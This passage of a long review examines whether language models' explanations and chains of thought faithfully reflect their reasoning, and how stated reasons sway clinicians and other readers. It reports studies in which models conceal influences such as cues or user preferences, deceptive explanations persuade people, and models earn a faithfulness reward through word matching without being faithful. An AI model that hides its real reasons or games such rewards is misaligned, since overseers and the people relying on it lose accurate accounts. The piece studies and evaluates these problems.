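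φ(*j*) = Σ *w*(*S*) · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is a set of other input tokens, *v*(*S*) is the probability of the model's output when it sees only those tokens, and *w*(*S*) is a weight that depends on the size of the set. The value is the average difference that token *j* makes when it joins the others. The number of sets doubles with each extra token, so they use a random sample of them.

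They calculate these values for the answer and for each token of the explanation, rescale them so that their sizes add up to 1, and average over the tokens of the explanation. This gives each input token a contribution *p*(*j*) to the answer and *e*(*j*) to the explanation. Their measure, *CC-SHAP*, is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σ *p*(*j*) · *e*(*j*) / (√Σ *p*(*j*)² · √Σ *e*(*j*)²)

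Suppose the patient's age, the stairs and his blood pressure contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the referral. If they contribute 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.17 / 0.66, or about 0.26. If they contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the explanation, it is about 0.99.

CC-SHAP needs no edited inputs and varies little from run to run, but it takes about four minutes per example. It also doesn't take the explanation's meaning into account. An assistant that wrote "His age played no part" would probably rely heavily on the "58" in the record to write that sentence, and could score well with a false statement. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say that CC-SHAP still measures only self-consistency. On the task where Llama 2 7B's scores ranged from 1 to 65 percent, no model had a CC-SHAP score above 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

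### Scoring the tests against known answers

To find out which test is right, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, because comparing the tests with each other only shows whether they agree. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made such explanations by changing the facts a model relies on. In their main experiments, they put false facts in the prompt. In one prompt, the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, the model should answer no in both cases, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is a faithful explanation of the answer to the first prompt and an unfaithful explanation of the answer to the second.

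A good test should give the faithful explanation in each pair the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which a test does this its *causal diagnosticity*. Guessing would score 0.5. They tried seven tests on four tasks with two small models, and no test did statistically significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements, but significantly so in only five. The table gives the results for chains of thought on the task with facts like Rihanna's profession.

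| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |

The test with dots picked the faithful explanation 82 percent of the time for one model but 28 percent for the other, a rate much worse than guessing. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cutting an explanation short can leave nonsense that changes the model's answer for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

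Some of their other low scores are weaker evidence against the tests than they look. The test with inserted words scored 0.000 throughout, and simulatability never exceeded 0.077. Both tests produce coarse scores, so they will often rate the two explanations in a pair the same, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Four of the other tests also did much worse when they used yes/no results instead of graded scores, with one falling from 0.824 to 0.008. The simulatability test was also unusual because the observer had to predict the answer to the original question. Both explanations about Rihanna point to "no", so they would almost certainly have led to the same prediction.

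Inserting false facts into the models didn't always work either. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the alternative. It nearly always did on the task in the table, but less than half the time on a task about capital cities. On the capital cities task, CC-SHAP scored 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen, but neither score is informative if the alteration failed.

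### When experts supply the answers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human judgment as the standard. Two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on logic, general facts, mathematics and biology, and labelled over 300 unfaithful. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, and the second most common was a one-sided choice of reasons. The researchers then ran 11 detection methods on the same chains and calculated an F1 score for each, which combines the share of flagged chains that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that were flagged.

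Language models that read the whole chain and judged its faithfulness usually did best. For Llama 3.1 8B's chains, their scores ranged from 67.8 to 79.2 out of 100. Adding mistakes to the chain worked fairly well on mathematics, because each step there depends on the one before. This method scored 66.7 for the same model. Methods based on token probabilities mostly did poorly.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the judges consistently outperform the alternatives, but their table has exceptions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biology chains, for example, removing steps scored 66.7 and the best judge scored 42.5.

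The labels also favour the language models used as judges. The experts couldn't see the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, which a judge can learn to spot too. The experts and the judges would probably both have accepted the smooth, false sentence about the stairs as faithful. The experts called 52 percent of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23 percent of those with right answers. Models may rationalise more when they are wrong, but readers may also find it easier to fault reasoning that ends in a mistake. Shen and colleagues present the visible signs as a proxy for actual unfaithfulness and plan to check them against the models' internals.

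The judges did worse on the more advanced models, which Shen and colleagues attribute to more sophisticated but misleading explanations. Part of the drop occurs because F1 falls when there are fewer unfaithful chains to find. On mathematics, random guessing scored 40.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 13.6 for Gemini. But on general facts, guessing scored 34.8 for both models, and the best judge's score still fell from 76.1 for Qwen to 50.9 for Gemini, so Shen and colleagues may be right about that drop.

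A third kind of check compares a new test with an established one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared how its measures ranked models with how verbalisation ranked them, and found that one measure, KL-Nec, was unreliable on its own. Such a check can catch a bad measure, but any fault in the established test carries over to the new one.

### The last line of the reasoning

A test can also fail because of how the reasoning text is laid out. The worked solutions in popular maths benchmarks usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, put errors into the last third of such solutions, gave them to Qwen 2.5 3B and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. Removing only the answer line and repeating the test on the same 300 problems reduced the drop to 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the last line,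 so the 76-point drop did not show that it relied on the final reasoning steps.

Garcia confirmed this by giving models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost always got the problem wrong. Larger models did so less often, and a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1 percent of the time. Garcia also found that models rarely settle on an answer early when they write the reasoning themselves, so the copying doesn't show that their own reasoning has no effect on their answers.

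Garcia recommends three controls for such studies:

- Check whether the model can solve the problem without any reasoning text.
- Record where the text states the answer.
- Put errors into every part of the text, not just one.

Among tests with added mistakes, the flaw is most serious when testers corrupt a finished text and leave its format intact. Lanham and colleagues, and later Jia and Mu, had the model write the rest of the reasoning after the error, so there was no old answer line left to copy.

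Copying also doesn't account for all the benefit of reasoning text. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) rewrote solutions in short and long versions. The long version's advantage was small, typically 1 to 4 percentage points, and depended heavily on how they checked that the two versions had the same content. When they replaced every number with a placeholder, so that models had to work out the answer instead of copying it, the advantage roughly tripled, while filler text of the same length brought none of it.

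### Are the tests unsuitable for self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves, because the tests rely on assumptions that language models violate. Jacovi and Goldberg first set out these assumptions.

Their first objection is that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance. This is a good reason to distrust a single run, but a tester can repeat the question, as *Walk the Talk?* did by collecting 50 answers to each version. Mayne and colleagues estimated that such randomness accounted for the smaller part of the prediction error. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask only that tests take randomness into account, not that testers abandon them.

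They also object that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter the output, so testers can't assume that similar inputs lead to similar decisions. In one sense, a test should detect this, because if a comma decides whether a man gets a heart scan, an explanation that omits the comma is incomplete. But a tester studying the effect of age also needs to know how often a trivial edit changes the answer. Suppose changing the age reverses 30 of 100 recommendations, and adding a stray comma reverses 8. Then about 8 of the 30 could be due to general instability. Mayne and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts and reached the same conclusions.

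The third objection is that tests which delete or mask part of the input assume that each part contributes independently. A model may instead fill the gap using what it learned in training. For example, it may still classify a film review as negative after the tester has removed every negative word. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that this result can still be evidence against an explanation that cited those words, since the model evidently did not need them.

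The objection is stronger when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the clinic's patient is 58 and his father died of a heart attack at 50, and the assistant would recommend a referral for either reason alone. Deleting just one of these facts wouldn't change the recommendation, so an explanation that truthfully cites both would fail the test for each. The tester has to change both at once to see that they matter. The paired records that Mayne and colleagues used allow this, because up to two features can differ. Real records also avoid the unnatural text that Herrewijnen and colleagues fear could make a model refuse to answer or give it patterns to exploit. This approach works for tables of patient data, but few other tasks have a supply of real examples that are nearly identical.

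The objections are reasons to run better experiments, and they apply mainly to tests that delete words or rely on a single run. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, but the best reply to them is based on it. Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation as a simple model of a complicated one, and judge it by how well it predicts the complicated model's behaviour on similar inputs. Anyone can measure this accuracy without access to the network.

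This reply doesn't answer Parcalabescu and Frank, because predictions are also about outputs. An explanation could predict outputs well and still misdescribe the computation. The clinician could accept that as long as the predictions held, but the predictions might fail on patients unlike those in the test, where the real process and the stated one could produce different outputs.

### Must a faithful explanation have caused the answer?

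In an online summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires only that the description be accurate, from *causal faithfulness*, which requires that the text helped produce the answer. The sentence "He is 58, so narrowed arteries are likely" is faithful only in the explanatory sense, because it correctly describes the assistant's criterion but has no effect on its answer.

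Shen and colleagues lean towards the causal standard. They count reasoning as unfaithful if its steps justify an answer that was already fixed. The best argument for this standard is that a model that needs its written steps to reach the right answer will make more mistakes if it leaves out a decisive one, whereas text the model doesn't use can be wrong without affecting the answer. Correcting an error in the written reasoning also can't change the answer unless the model uses that reasoning. Mayne and colleagues accept that explanations seem more faithful when they are causally important.

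But the causal standard rules out every post-hoc explanation, even an accurate one such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's about pre-eclampsia. An explanation can also cause the answer and still be inaccurate, as in the cosine problem, where the model wrote down a number it had obtained by working backwards. Mayne and colleagues also call the causal standard "unsustainable" because, as models improve, they will do more of their reasoning in a single pass through the network, before writing anything, and fewer of their explanations will influence the answer.

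The descriptive standard seems the better definition, because the clinician wants to know what the recommendation depends on, and she can learn that from the sentence about age. But causal explanations could still matter even if they become rare. If models stop needing their written reasoning, one of the few pressures that keep it accurate will disappear, and testers will have more reason to check each description against the model's behaviour.

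### Tests that lose their signal

Cue tests depend on models being misled, so they stop working when models ignore the cues. Mayne and colleagues call this the *vanishing signal problem*. They report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the usual cues reliably, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They quote the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

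A verbalisation rate is hard to estimate when a model rarely follows the cue, because the rate is calculated only from answers that follow it. Suppose an older model follows a cue on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions it in 50 of those answers. Its verbalisation rate is 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 32 percent. If a newer model follows the cue on only 4 questions and mentions it once, its rate is also 25 percent, but the interval is about 1 to 81 percent. Those four questions are probably also unusual, because the model was unsure of the answers. Tests that look for contradictions have the same problem, since Arcuschin and colleagues found only two suspicious pairs in thousands for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Garcia's wrong answer lines would provide almost no evidence about a model that follows them 1 percent of the time.

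Cues still influence recent models in some settings, though. Afolabi and colleagues got Claude 4.1 Opus, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose a wrong medical answer in most cases by naming it as correct. Gema and colleagues found that a user's political or ethical preference often influenced large models from 2026 without the models disclosing it. Greater ability helps a model resist a false answer key, but a question about resettling refugees has no correct answer to help it resist the user's preference.

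NSG should stay useful for longer, because a good model ought to change its answer when relevant facts change, however capable it is. It could become less useful if observers learn to predict a model so well without the explanation that there is little room for improvement. Because NSG is an average, it can't rule out rare but serious failures. Mayne and colleagues also calculated it only for choices between two answers. The models in their experiments had no clear reason to misreport how they decided, so the results don't show whether a model that explained itself accurately there would still do so when it had an incentive to hide its reasoning.

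## Do stated reasons help people judge whether to follow the system?

The tests described so far need altered inputs, repeated runs or access to the network, but the clinician has only one message and a few minutes to judge whether to follow its advice. Researchers call acting on a system's advice *reliance*, and acting on wrong advice *overreliance*. An explanation improves people's judgment only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. If it makes them accept more of both equally, it only raises reliance.

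### Can readers tell which step depends on which?

Someone who reads a chain of thought will probably look for the steps that led to the conclusion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify these steps. They took reasoning by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B on 15 easy maths problems and split it into sentences. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. The models always picked their most probable next token, so the change couldn't be due to random sampling.

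Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about text written by a model. For each question, they had to pick which of four marked sentences a later sentence depended on. They also saw what the model wrote when the correct sentence was removed. On average they got 29.0 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody got more than 48 percent. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than the others, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

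In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." This remark contains no facts about James, but without it the model went on to write a different kind of sentence. Many readers would presumably pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the model didn't need that sentence because the distance was already in the problem.

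The participants may therefore have looked for what justified a sentence when they were supposed to identify what triggered it. The test also doesn't measure whether a deleted sentence affected the final answer, which was correct for every problem. A clinician could fail this test and still recognise the fact that determined a referral.

Accuracy differed between models, though Levy and colleagues call the failure universal. Participants answered 37.8 percent of questions correctly for DeepSeek R1's reasoning and only 20.9 percent for Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Agreement among participants was also a weak sign that they were right. On half the questions, at least 50 percent of them chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct only about 40 percent of the time.

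### Longer explanations and more confidence

An operator can also judge whether an answer is likely to be right without considering how the system produced the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from a language model were correct. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with the model's answer and explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now long out of date.

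The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which participants couldn't see. They used the AUC to measure how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while estimates from people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore held a good deal of information about their likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

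A second measure, the *expected calibration error*, compares stated confidence with actual accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*(*m*) / *N*) · |conf(*m*) − acc(*m*)|

To calculate calibration error, the estimates are sorted into bands of similar confidence. The error is the average gap between the mean confidence and the share of right answers in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident about 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50 percent confident about 40 others, of which 20 are right. The gap is 0.30 in the first band and zero in the second, so the error is 0.6 · 0.30 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.18. Participants had a larger calibration error than the models, and on the exam questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right.

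In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident, but people told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the long explanations (AUC 0.54) as with the shortest (0.57).

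The researchers rotated the phrases about certainty across questions, so the phrases were unrelated to whether the answer was right. With the shortest version, participants could therefore rely only on what they already knew, and a hundred words of reasons did not help them judge any better. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so they could do little to check the reasons. Hong and Roth's volunteers likewise became more confident with explanations but hardly any more accurate.

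### Accepting right and wrong advice

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional system called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. Its reply was either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows what participants did with Theta's advice.

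| Theta's reply | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 32.8% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 21.8% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 26.6% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 20.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

With a bare answer, people accepted wrong advice more often than right advice, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The changes from that first row are more informative. An explanation raised acceptance of right advice by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong advice by 4.6. This gap isn't clear evidence of better judgment, because Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases, and acceptance of wrong advice had less room to rise. They conclude that explanations increase reliance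 on both.

Sources helped more clearly, raising acceptance of right advice by 6.2 points and lowering acceptance of wrong advice by 10.0. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. Even those who opened links usually answered wrong in these cases. They may also have been more careful to begin with, since people chose whether to click. All the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages might just make wrong advice look better supported.

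Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted wrong advice 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it didn't. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

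Before this experiment, the same team watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them took its replies as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, especially when the replies went step by step or cited sources. Several participants who knew a lot about language models disagreed. People who read replies this way may treat an argument for an answer as evidence about the system, which is the mistake the clinician made with the stairs.

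### Reasons for false claims

An explanation can also make a false claim more convincing. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) defines a deceptive explanation as one that argues that something true is false or something false is true, whether or not the model intends to deceive. To produce such explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." about false headlines.

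In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. The effect sizes come from an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, so the verdict itself had the larger effect.

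Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They measured persuasion by how much people changed their ratings, which may have exaggerated the difference. Someone who rates a true headline 4.5 out of 5 can move up by only half a point after an honest explanation, but down by 3.5 points after a deceptive one.

Readers were somewhat less persuaded by bad logic. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones, although the corresponding effect for true headlines was not statistically significant. A clinician can similarly discount "His cholesterol is normal, so his heart is healthy", because normal cholesterol does not guarantee a healthy heart. But checking the logic alone will not help her detect a false premise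 in a valid argument.

People who rated their knowledge of a topic more highly believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Checking facts is also harder than it sounds. The earlier version of the paper included trivia, and one example mistakenly labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange.

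### A directive or a description

The clinician's assistant could report only its findings, without a recommendation. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

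One group got no advice. The others got advice from GPT-2, a language model the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a directive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the directive version recommended it and the flag version showed nothing.

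The table shows how the model's advice to call the police changed the odds that people called. An odds ratio of 1 means the advice had no effect. If someone would otherwise call the police in 20 of 100 cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 means they would call in about 41.

| Advice | Clinicians | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Directive from the unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Directive from the biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
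| Flag from the unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag from the biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Participants treated the men alike when they had no advice. When the biased model gave directives, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for men described as Muslim as for men whose summaries didn't mention religion. For the other participants, the odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high. When the same model gave flags instead, neither clinicians nor the other participants showed a significant difference. However, the experiment may have missed some existing bias, because the summaries stated race and religion outright, which could have put people on their guard.

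Adam and colleagues think that directives encouraged blind acceptance, while flags gave people leeway to correct the model. This may be because a directive contains the whole decision, so the participant has to either obey it or overrule it. A flag supplies only one of the facts the decision depends on, so the participant still has to judge whether this man is likely to turn violent, with help from the call summary. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, makes the related point that a recommendation already includes a judgment about what matters, whereas a description leaves that judgment to the person. Even a description isn't free of values, though, because someone had to decide that the system should flag violence and not, say, the risk that armed officers pose to the patient.

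Clinicians also followed the unbiased model's good advice much less closely when it came as flags instead of directives, and those flags had no clear effect on the other participants. Much of the benefit of flags could therefore come from people relying less on the model. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased flags and not to the biased ones, which suggests better judgment, but by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Adam and colleagues say the difference may have arisen because the biased model suggested the police so often that clinicians stopped finding its flags reasonable.

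### Marking doubtful advice

A system can give a directive and also show where it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording of an explanation matched the model's own confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only with doubtful answers. From their existing data, they kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The real effect could be larger, because participants had not used a system with consistently reliable phrases and so had no chance to learn to trust them.

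But the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the experiments with these questions, people agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Knowing that advice is doubtful doesn't help people much if they have no better alternative. A clinician usually has one, because she can examine the patient again or ask a cardiologist.

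A warning about a whole message also doesn't show the reader which part might be wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions in an explanation and highlight them. They didn't test this, and they say earlier studies found that some ways of showing uncertainty helped while others did not. The idea seems well suited to directions through a building, because a walker who saw "turn left at the easel" marked as doubtful could check for the easel before turning. But people may assume unmarked steps are safe, so an error that the software misses could do more harm than it would without any marks.

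### Radiologists who did better with reasons

The most favourable evidence comes from readers who could check the reasons for themselves. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

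- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points better than those who saw five. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list of five clearly improved accuracy over working alone. Length can't explain the advantage of the step-by-step explanations, since they averaged 189 words and the lists of five averaged 209.

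The paper's example is a 59-year-old woman with tumours in her liver and spine and a painful eye that had been blind for years. She had melanoma that had started in the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and didn't mention melanoma. The step-by-step text named melanoma and explained what each finding suggested, so a radiologist could compare every point with the description and the scans. The text also listed the removal of the eye under "Pathological Confirmation", an overstatement the radiologist could have caught because the description gives no laboratory result.

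Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The trade article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists relied more appropriately on the step-by-step advice and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when given the lists. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence. The opposite happened with trivia questions, where explanations made people accept more wrong advice.

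But part of the gain may come from more accurate diagnoses by the model. The researchers used a different prompt for each format and kept the model's output, so the diagnoses could differ too. They were right in 80 percent of cases with step-by-step reasons and 75 percent without reasons. A radiologist who copied every answer would have scored 5 points higher with the step-by-step advice, even without reading the reasons. A cleaner test would attach different explanations to the same diagnosis. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts, the gain over working alone fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points. That adjustment may be too strict, because an explanation could help by giving doctors more to read and think about.

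The study calls these explanations chains of thought, but the published example is a post-hoc explanation because it gives the diagnosis first and the reasons after. The explanations helped by giving experts an argument they could check, though the experiment does not show whether the stated reasons were faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis.

In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) found that three experienced doctors agreed with diagnoses more often after reading a language model's explanations. Between 5 and 30 percent of the explanations contained potential errors. This earlier evidence is harder to interpret because the explanations could have helped the doctors understand the diagnoses better or persuaded them to agree.

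### When a reason helps

Unlike most participants in the other studies, the radiologists had independent evidence and the training to interpret it. The system's explanation directed their attention to something they could look at themselves. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. Every kind of explanation improved their accuracy, but largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations from a language model were especially persuasive. Deferring works as long as the system is usually right, but it gives people no protection when the system is wrong.

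Expertise alone isn't enough for people to judge whether to follow the system. The clinicians in the crisis line experiment followed biased directives almost as readily as everyone else, although the decision was only partly medical and the message gave them a conclusion with no reasons to examine. Readers must also make the effort to check, as people's response to Theta's contradictions shows. Danry and colleagues describe designs that restrict access to the AI's recommendation so that people have to think for themselves. In a study of food choices, these designs reduced overreliance, but people found them more demanding, which might discourage them from using such a system.

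Checking a stated reason takes time that some operators don't have. People who opened Theta's links spent about twice as long on a question as those who had links but didn't open them. A pilot with five seconds to respond to a collision warning can't weigh an argument, and replacing "Level off" with a description of the traffic would bring back the delay and confusion that the phrase was meant to remove. When decisions are this fast, the system's designers and regulators have to examine the reasons in advance. The clinician has minutes, which may be enough to compare a short reason with the record but not to follow eleven pages of reasoning.

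Even a careful check can only find faults in the reason the system gives. The sentence about the stairs would pass, although the patient's age decided the recommendation. If the system had a bias like the one in the crisis line experiment, its explanations could cite the caller's agitation and leave out his race, and each one might still pass.

Whether an explanation is worth the extra reliance also depends on how much harm mistakes do. In the experiment with Theta, half the advice was right, and explanations led people to accept about 5.5 more right pieces and 2.3 more wrong pieces for every 100 given. On these figures, explanations help overall unless accepting a wrong piece of advice does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. If 90 percent of the advice were right and people reacted in the same way, the threshold would be about 22 times. These numbers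 come from trivia questions and wouldn't carry over exactly to a clinic, but the same trade-off applies there. A patient has an unnecessary scan if the clinician follows wrong advice to refer him, but he could die of a heart attack if she follows wrong advice not to, so a persuasive reason not to refer needs a much closer check.

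## Can training make explanations more faithful and easier to read?

If the assistant in the clinic never mentions age in its explanations, reading them more carefully won't tell the clinician whether age affected its answers. The developers would have to train the assistant to explain itself differently. Training needs a score for each explanation, but nobody has a list of the assistant's real reasons to check them against. Researchers instead reward something they can measure, such as whether the explanation mentions a change that altered the answer, or whether a weaker model can check the reasoning. The model learns whatever raises the score, which may not make its explanations more faithful or easier to read.

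### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

Cheah and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to mention factors that influenced their answers and leave out factors that didn't. They used questions about social situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. They either inserted an ordinary word into each question or added someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". They recorded whether the addition changed the model's answer, and balanced the data so that it did in half the cases.

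Researchers used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce outputs it is given, to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition changed their answer. On new questions of the same kind, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for inserted words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. Llama also reached high scores, but the published table lists them under the model trained on the other kind of addition, which looks like a labelling mistake.

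When the researchers asked the same models to explain their answers, the models often gave generic reasons or wrote that the added word had not affected their decision. They had learned to detect an influence but not to disclose it. The yes/no question directs a model's attention to the added word, whereas a model explaining its answer has to mention the word unprompted.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own explanations and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each altered question, the model received its earlier answer and wrote 16 explanations. Each explanation earned

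*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, and 0 otherwise

where *I* is 1 if the addition changed the answer and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions it. In the clinic, an explanation would earn the reward for mentioning the patient's age, which changes the recommendation, and for leaving out a postcode that makes no difference.

This taught the models to disclose influences. On opinions, the phi correlation between influence and mention rose from 0.038 to 0.664 for Llama and from 0.058 to 0.607 for Qwen. On inserted words, it rose from 0.048 to 0.536 for Llama and from 0.210 to 0.404 for Qwen.

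### How a model could earn that reward without being faithful

Because the data are balanced, a model that mentioned every addition would earn the reward only half the time, as would a model that never mentioned any. Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to copy the question into the explanation, and found no significant increase in shared wording. The explanations got shorter, especially when they didn't mention the addition. A short explanation is less likely to name a harmless word by accident, but it may leave out context that the reader needs.

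The researchers detected mentions by matching words, and two of their published examples show how this can fail. In one, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and gets straight to the point, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting "tutorially" into the option Llama had chosen made it switch to the option that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama explained that Remy would carry on without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts Llama's answer, but it received the full reward because it contains the inserted word.

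In the other example, the word "smilingly" changed Qwen's judgment of whether a statement about a model at a photo shoot followed from a description. Qwen explained that the statement introduced "the idea of smiling", which the description did not mention. This is a good explanation, but it got no credit because the software didn't count "smiling" as a mention of "smilingly".

For opinions, a model could also score well without any access to its own reasons, by mentioning the teacher whenever it agreed with the teacher. The teacher's suggested answer is always wrong, so if the model gives that answer, the suggestion is probably the reason.

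Training may also have changed the models' decisions. The researchers recorded only once, before training, which additions were influential. The paper is inconsistent about whether its final scores use those old decisions or new ones. If the scores use the old ones, the explanations could be accurate about the untrained model but less accurate about the trained one.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts another answer

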